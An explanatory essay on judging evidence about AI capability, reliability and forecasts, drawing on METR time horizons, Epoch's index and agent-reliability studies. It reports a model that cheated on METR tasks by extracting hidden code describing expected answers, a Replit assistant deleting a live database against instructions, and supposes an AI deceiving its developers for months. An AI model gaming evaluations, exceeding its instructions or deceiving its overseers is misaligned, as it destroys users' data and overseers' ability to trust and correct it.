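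Even a valid test's average score can hide important weaknesses. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that scored 54 percent on a mathematics benchmark, but between 27 and 74 percent on individual topics. A student who relied on the average would badly overestimate the model's ability on its weakest topic.

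### Successes can be anecdotes too

The same standard should apply to impressive results. In 2023 Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4 published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which contains the unicorn drawing that Bowman later warned about. They asked for the drawing three times over about a month, while OpenAI was still improving the model, and each unicorn was better than the last. They also removed the horn from the drawing's code, and GPT-4 put it back when asked.

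Asking GPT-4 to add the unicorn's horn was a sensible check, because this would have been difficult for a model that had only memorised a drawing. The researchers admitted that their approach was informal. But they chose which examples to show, and the public never got the version of GPT-4 they had used, so readers couldn't tell how often it failed at similar drawings. A better test would have used a list of animals fixed in advance and judges who didn't know which model had made each drawing.

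In 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which would be a far greater achievement. Lucky guessing doesn't produce valid proofs of famous problems, so a correct proof would be strong evidence of what those models can do. It still wouldn't show how often they solve research problems, how many others they tried without success or how much human experts helped. A sceptic could also reasonably ask how much of the proof was already in the literature, because models are particularly good at finding obscure references, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

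The test in that article gives a better idea of how reliable AI is at research mathematics. Its organisers paid experts to meet at Harvard for two days and review the models' answers. The experts accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as many mathematics journals do. Some answers were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain, but readers could see the failures as well as the successes.

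A fixed list of unsolved problems can do the same for claims of discovery. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a benchmark, announced in September 2026, of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were still open in August. If a model solves five, everyone will know that it didn't solve the other 63. But the list contains only problems that its curator thought significant, so it won't show how models do in mathematics as a whole.

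### What examples are good for

Doctors take single cases seriously. They publish case reports, which describe one patient, or a few, with something unusual. In June 1981 the United States Centers for Disease Control published a report on five young men in Los Angeles who had a rare form of pneumonia. These were the first published cases of what doctors later named AIDS. Five cases couldn't show how common the disease was or what caused it, but after the report, doctors elsewhere knew what to look for and researchers could start counting cases.

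An AI failure can be useful in the same way when it reveals a type of mistake nobody was testing for. The car wash question began as one person's post, and within months researchers had built large sets of related questions. Benchmarks leave many such gaps. Bohacek and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found that the least-tested subjects included how an assistant should respond when asked to play a role. A user could easily run into a serious problem with role-play even if every published score looked fine.

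Single examples can also show whether a score means what people think it means. For example, anyone who compares the `get_annotation` task's description with its tests can see that a correct solution might fail. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers examine individual errors for this reason. They cite work by Phuong and colleagues, who ran repeated trials and found that a model's highest scores came from answers it was unlikely to give. The model could do the tasks but rarely did, and one attempt at each task would probably not have shown this.

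A medical case report normally includes the patient's history, test results and treatment, so that other doctors can recognise a similar case. A report of an AI failure needs similar detail, including the attempts that went well, so that others can test for the same type of mistake.

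## When does unreliability matter, and when is one success enough?

A wrong answer can be a good reason not to leave a model alone with the work, even when it doesn't show that the model lacks an ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that help a person from agents that work unattended. An agent is an LLM that carries out a series of actions with tools. A programmer can read an agent's code before using it, so a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes. If an agent issues refunds by itself, every mistake reaches a customer. An agent that gets 90 percent of its tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but too unreliable to work unattended.

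OpenAI's researchers make heavy use of agents that often fail. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The median researcher still used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and heavy use doesn't prove that the agents were worth the money. But these users can recognise bad work and throw it away, though doing so takes effort. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work that looks finished may contain mistakes that need a lot of correction.

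### How small errors add up

The arithmetic that makes long Tower of Hanoi puzzles hard applies to ordinary jobs too. Suppose a job has 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the job correctly 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). At 95 percent per step, it finishes correctly only 36 percent of the time. To get 99 percent of such jobs right, it could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

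Agents do seem to have this problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

Checking can help a great deal. Suppose something checks each step, catches a share c of the mistakes and never rejects a correct step. The agent then gets one more try, with the same chance p of being right. Its chance of getting the step right rises from p to

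p + (1 − p) × c × p.

The table shows how often the agent would finish all 20 steps correctly.

| Steps right at the first try | No checking | Half of mistakes caught | 90% caught | All caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 86% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |

A second try won't help if the agent makes the same mistake again, and some mistakes can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A check would have helped only if it came before the deletion.

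The agent also can't always check its own work. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then checked whether successes got higher ratings than failures. On a customer service benchmark, newer models were generally better at telling the two apart. On GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant, they hadn't noticeably improved, and some of the most recent were worse. If an agent is 70 percent confident about everything and right 70 percent of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but useless for deciding which work to redo. A program that tests the result is a better check where one exists.

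### Time horizons

METR measures how long a task can be before an AI system becomes too unreliable to complete it at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
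3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is where it crosses 80 percent.

If t is the human time and h is the 50 percent horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where a larger b means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

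A model's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can be very far apart. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (rounded to 4 hours 50 in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein), but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. So anyone who wanted it to succeed four times out of five instead of half the time had to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

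Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons, which are close to 30 minutes and 5 hours, also differ greatly in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI, while longer tasks got steadily harder. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

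METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts its 80 percent horizon at about 4 hours. The first would still be at least four times the second, but nobody can say whether the gap has narrowed, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The estimates were already very uncertain for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50 percent horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

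METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. To measure one, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99 percent gives about 7 seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the curve's shape in a range with little data to check it. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly to the two it does publish. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that we can't know this without data at 95 or 99 percent. He is right that the data is missing, and unattended work often requires success rates that high.

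METR's tasks are also more forgiving than much real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to METR's own admission that mistakes carry a heavy penalty in very few of them. Naam used data from inside AI companies to calculate that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the difference from METR's figures arises because METR's testers are new to the code they work on, and an expert who already knows it might finish as much as ten times faster. Even so, a person choosing which jobs to hand over should trust a benchmark horizon less than a trial on their own work.

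### Has reliability improved as fast as capability?

On METR's tasks, the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, which suggests that reliability has improved along with capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

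Rabanser and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA's 165 tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. The models had become much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

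The agents usually coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. They also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The newest models broke the airline's rules far less often than older ones, and their stated confidence was closer to their success rate. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

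The two studies disagree partly because they mean different things by reliability. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's results by averaging

(2p − 1)²

over all the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on one task. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. An agent that approves the same valid refund in three attempts out of five scores only 0.04.

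This consistency score can fall when a model gets better. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, it has gained an ability, but its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. Low consistency in a newer model may therefore mean that it can solve more tasks some of the time. Rabanser and colleagues separated reliability from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails the same 40 percent of tasks, its owner can give those tasks to somebody else, but if it fails 40 percent of the time on every task, its owner has to check everything.

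So models can succeed more often at tasks of a given length, as METR found, and still be erratic on tasks they have only partly learned. Rabanser and colleagues' evidence for a general lag is limited, since they used only two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each, but it does show that higher accuracy hasn't automatically made agents consistent. They grant that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks.

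### When one success is enough

In some kinds of work, a failed attempt does little harm. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A model that succeeds only 10 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of at least one success in 20 tries. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time has only a 59 percent chance of handling the same request correctly five times in a row. An airline needs a high pass^k, while someone looking for a single good idea may only need a high pass@k.

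Searching for a mathematical proof needs only one success. A model can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests every step. If 19 proofs fail and the twentieth passes, the mathematician has a valid proof and has lost only some computing time. Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. Marcus accepts that current methods probably work best in fields like mathematics and coding, where programs can check the result.

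Twenty tries are much less useful without a good way to recognise success. A person who picks one of the answers at random has only a 10 percent chance of getting a correct one. Suppose instead that an imperfect checker accepts every correct answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. If the model is right 10 percent of the time, nearly a third of the accepted answers will be wrong.

More tries also won't help with a task the model can never do. METR found that on tasks taking people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks it always failed were impossible for it, unlimited retries could raise its success rate only from about half to about two-thirds.

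Much valuable work can't be checked automatically. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an expert needs an hour to judge each attempt, judging 20 attempts takes 20 hours, however little it costs to run the model.

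### A simulated attack on a network

One success may also be enough to cause harm. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested the following month, finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

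A contractor who finished only three out of ten jobs would soon be out of work, but an attacker with the same 30 percent success rate would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If that rate were estimated from only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Even at 7 percent, the attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time.

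These figures apply only where failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker, as in the exercise. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. On a well-defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later attempts harder. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it and it already had network access, but AISI could not conclude this about well-defended systems. However, an attacker could try many weakly defended organisations and would need to succeed against only one.

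### Does general intelligence have to be trustworthy?

In 2022 Marcus wrote that the core problem with large language models "has always been that these systems aren't stable or trustworthy", and in May 2026 he still called reliability the key problem. His position implies that a system people can't trust isn't a general intelligence, however impressive its best work is.

This is a reasonable way to use the term. A capable colleague is valuable largely because others can hand over a job and stop thinking about it. They can't do that with an agent whose mistakes they can't predict. People make mistakes too, but an experienced employee often knows when to ask for help, and the agents on GAIA had not become better at that. If "general intelligence" means something that can take over most human jobs unsupervised, the evidence on reliability counts heavily against saying it has arrived.

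But a system can change the world or do great damage without meeting that definition. OpenAI's researchers relied on agents that failed more than half of their longer tasks, and Mythos Preview failed most of its attacks on AISI's network. Unreliability can also be dangerous in itself, as it was when Replit's assistant deleted the database. Silly mistakes, or even a lack of general intelligence, are therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

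The reply also has a limit, because some dangerous plans need reliability. An AI system that tried to deceive its developers for months might get only one chance, since a single obvious slip could lead them to shut it down. If such a plan had 20 independent steps and the system got each one right 95 percent of the time, the plan would fail 64 percent of the time. The system's unreliability would offer some protection, but a 36 percent chance of success would still be far too high to accept.

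## What evidence bears on long-run forecasts of AI capability?

Evidence favours one forecast over another only if it is more probable under that forecast. Suppose some people expect AI to do nearly all intellectual work as well as humans by 2032, while others think this won't happen before 2045. The first group still expects the chatbots of 2026 to make silly mistakes, so they might give a 98 percent chance that somebody will post a new example this month. The second group might give 99.9 percent. When an example appears, the likelihood ratio is 99.9 to 98, or about 1.02 to 1 in favour of the slower forecast. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely should then raise the probability of the slower one from 50 to 50.5 percent.

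A hundred such posts don't add much either. Most of them come from the same few models with the same weaknesses, so anyone who has seen the first few can predict the rest. Their ratios would multiply to about 7 to 1 only if the posts were independent.

A class of errors that stays just as common through several generations of models is much better evidence. Suppose testers define the class in advance, developers try to fix it, and the error rate hardly changes over four generations. This result might have a 60 percent chance if the slow view is right and only a 10 percent chance if the fast view is right, a ratio of 6 to 1. The onlooker should then raise the probability of the slow view from 50 percent to 86 percent. If the error rate falls sharply instead, the ratio is 90 to 40 in favor of the fast view, and the onlooker should lower the probability of the slow view from 50 percent to 31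 percent.

The class of failure also has to matter to the forecast. If chatbots were still miscounting letters in 2035, they could do almost any job anyway by using a program to count. A persistent failure to notice that a plan can't work would be far more serious. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about the right ones, but anyone who offers a failure as evidence about the future should be able to give their own rough numbers.

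### Time horizons and their ceiling

The best-known trend in AI is the growth of METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and 196 days over the whole period. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, so 89 days was probably a little too short. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

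These rates produce very different forecasts. The table starts from 16 hours, a level Claude Mythos Preview had reached or passed in early 2026, and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 275 hours | 4,700 hours (over two working years) |
| 4 months | 128 hours | 1,024 hours (six working months) |
| 7 months | 53 hours | 172 hours (one working month) |

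The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people, including errors that arise when few people finish a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but at a doubling time of four months that is only about five months of progress. METR may also have hired better people for the harder tasks, which might change the growth rate itself, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

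Equal growth on the chart can reflect unequal progress. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025. Some of the growth in those years was therefore easier to achieve than it looks, and the growth since then is more impressive.

The bigger problem is that METR has too few very long tasks to measure the most capable models. Once a model completes most of them, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent lies beyond the data. In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software (METR 2026). On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

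| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR didn't consider any of the estimates a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible judgment about one model, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result can't also confirm the trend.

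In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. The original tasks were all in software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to study other areas, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Forecasters therefore can't simply apply dates from the software chart to AI in general.

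### The Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A benchmark that every model passes can't separate the best models, and few models take every test, so a simple average would be misleading. Epoch instead estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, and looks for the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

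where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. It later estimated that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress therefore sped up once, at about the time companies began to train reasoning models, and Epoch's figures don't show a clear second speedup since.

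Naam notes that each doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon has coincided with a gain of about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to the direct estimates. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but the two measures aren't independent, because both rely mostly on clearly defined tasks that a program can mark, and companies train their models on similar tasks. The ECI is also affected by any errors and leaked answers in the benchmarks it combines.

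### Computing power

Companies have made AI better partly by using more computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind the leading models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. Much of this growth comes from higher spending. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), the four companies planned to invest 77 percent more that year than in 2025. At that growth rate, they would spend about $12.6 trillion in 2031, roughly a tenth of the world's current annual output. Better chips and more efficient methods can only partly make up for slower spending.

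Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, said in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Part of his reasoning concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. If a company spends 1 percent of its training budget on reinforcement learning, spending ten times as much on it raises the total by only 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, another tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. Some of the fast progress since 2024 may therefore have come from a cheap increase that companies can't repeat.

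Ord's argument is relevant because he gives a date by which the slow view should start to look right. If the ECI is still rising by 14 points or more a year at the end of 2028, his forecast will have done badly. But he assumes that people will keep doing most of the research, which companies are trying to change.

### AI that helps to build AI

If AI speeds up AI research, each model can help produce its successor sooner. This is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), and a runaway version of it is called an intelligence explosion. Evidence about RSI is especially important to a forecast because it bears on whether the other trends will change.

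Anthropic has set a threshold at which its models speed up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, it said it didn't believe they had reached that threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, was less reassuring. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. Their main result, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, the researchers estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

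Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI use accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20 percent without AI. AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling, so Anthropic's August finding and METR's estimate could both be roughly right. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the report as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already.

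Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that it had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that critics question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

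The speed-up has other possible explanations, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't one of them. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Zvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. Three stronger models that Anthropic had not released make the acceleration harder to dismiss, but their scores come from Anthropic.

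METR's researchers also found that Anthropic's staff reported large benefits from AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. METR (2026) had concluded in May that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such things badly.

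OpenAI's figures show why the amount of work AI does should be separated from its results. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that agents' work rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. But by OpenAI's own version of the ECI, the company has progressed by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent faster than Epoch's figure of 14 for the whole field. Some of the benefit may appear later, since a model takes months to develop. OpenAI's researchers also said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models. When OpenAI published earlier figures in September, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objected similarly that researchers were running more experiments but also had much more compute.

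Even a true doubling wouldn't show that an explosion is coming. Suppose the first round of improvement takes six months, and each later round takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The rounds take 6 months, 4.8 months, 3.8 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within 30 months. If each round instead takes 10 percent longer than the one before, because the remaining problems are harder, progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

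Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a strong update towards AI soon automating AI research, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He thinks a doubling of pace with no sign of a bottleneck rules out the claim that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop AI labour from helping much. It doesn't rule out a shortage later, when far more AI labour is competing for the same chips. METR foresaw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view had changed several times as it got more information.

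### Results from real work

AI's results in ordinary jobs are closer to what most people want to forecast, but harder to interpret. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours and, by the company's estimate, raised it from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that real progress is far slower than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

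Both can be right, because they concern different levels of reliability. If we fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to just over two hours in October. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough, because it uses two points from each month and extrapolates to much shorter tasks, but it shows how agents can become far more useful on long jobs while remaining unreliable on fairly short ones. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they give better agents harder work, the success rate will understate the improvement.

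Naam calculates that estimating the 80 percent horizon from the ECI and METR's chart gives a figure 33 times higher than OpenAI's real one and 41 times higher than Google's. At a four-month doubling time, a fixed gap of 33 times would delay a forecast by only about 20 months. His stronger argument is that the gap is growing, which would keep lengthening the delay. He has only a few months of detailed data from one company to support this, so we would learn much more from another year of the same figures.

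Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two models with the highest ECI scores, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small organisation with its own standards, but the result is a reason not to treat a high ECI score as readiness for a job.

Revenue can show whether customers find AI useful enough to pay for. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But combined growth can speed up even if no single company's growth does. If one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5 times a year, and another has revenue of 10 and grows tenfold, the total grows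 4.2 times in the first year and 5.1 times in the next. Todd thinks something like this has happened, with OpenAI growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times. For him, the important question is whether Anthropic can keep growing this fast once it earns most of the combined revenue.

### When trends break

A trend that is about to level off can look exactly like one that will continue. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every four months and would now be 16 hours on an exponential curve. On a curve that levels off at 1,000 hours, it would be 15.7 hours today, and no existing test could detect the difference. In a year, the two curves would reach 128 and 113 hours. In four years, they would reach more than 32 working years and about six working months.

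METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. It doesn't fit a curve with a ceiling because small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a reason not to estimate a ceiling, but not evidence that none exists.

Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun as saying that LLMs are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the trend lines could rise for years on tasks that suit LLMs while LLMs never learn to do the other tasks well. A defender of the trend can reply that it has already continued through changes of method, since the top systems now use tools and long reasoning, which earlier ones did not. The trend covers what the whole industry achieves, whatever designs it uses.

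The type of task may be a more immediate limit. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. The fast view is right only if skills learned on checkable work carry over to such tasks, or if AI learns judgment in some other way. Evidence on whether either will happen would be more useful for long-run forecasts than another high score on a coding test.

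The faster forecasts assume that the trends will continue or speed up. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that if the trend held, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a prediction. After METR's report on Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". Mother Jones notes that even people who worry about extreme risks mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

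Extrapolating past progress in a straight line will also underestimate future progress if advances in AI speed up AI research. People who distrust trends therefore have to accept a wider range of dates, both earlier and later, rather than conclude that progress will be slow.

### What forecasters expect, and how they have done

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median 80 percent chance that most of the institute's expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, although medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

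These dates are decades later than OpenAI's target partly because the institute's definition of AGI is much more demanding. Its AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An automated AI researcher could arrive long before that. The survey also came before METR's report on Anthropic, so it doesn't show what the same people would say now.

Many forecasters have predicted slower progress than occurred. In a 2021 essay, nost accepted that larger models would keep getting better at predicting text, but doubted that this would make them much more intelligent at any practical size. He expected future models to be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and thought little would come of their abstract reasoning. Later models have done far better at mathematics and programming than this suggested. They are an imperfect test of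 his view, because companies also added new kinds of training, and he published the essay as an unfinished draft that he no longer fully endorsed. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably good arguments that the 50 percent horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. It was then 2 hours 17 minutes, for GPT-5, and METR's central estimate passed eight hours six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6. Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat but not much faster than before. But according to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which now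 looks too low if METR is right about Anthropic.

*AI 2027* has a similarly mixed record. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario's fastest curve put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes, which the commenter called strong evidence against the curve. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached only 27 minutes, so the forecast for 2025 was badly wrong. But Naam's figures put Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours in early 2026. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks by then, but the predicted level seems to have arrived only a few months late. When a quantity doubles every few months, a forecast of its level can be off by a factor of eight even if the quantity reaches that level less than a year late.

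### The evidence in late 2026

| Kind of evidence | What a fast view expects | What a slow view expects | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new silly error | More of them for now | More of them for now | People still find them, which hardly favours either view |
| A class of errors over several generations | Error rates fall quickly | Some important classes stay flat | Models largely closed the gaps on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but new weaknesses keep appearing |
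| METR's time horizons | Doubling every four months or faster | Growth slows, especially outside software | Estimates run from 89 days to seven months, and the older tasks can't measure the best models |
| Capabilities Index | Yearly gains increase | Yearly gains shrink | 14 points a year by Epoch's estimate, 16.4 by OpenAI's own version |
| Compute | Growth lasts until AI does most AI research | Cost slows growth from about 2027 | Investment was still rising fast in 2026, so Ord's forecast is untested |
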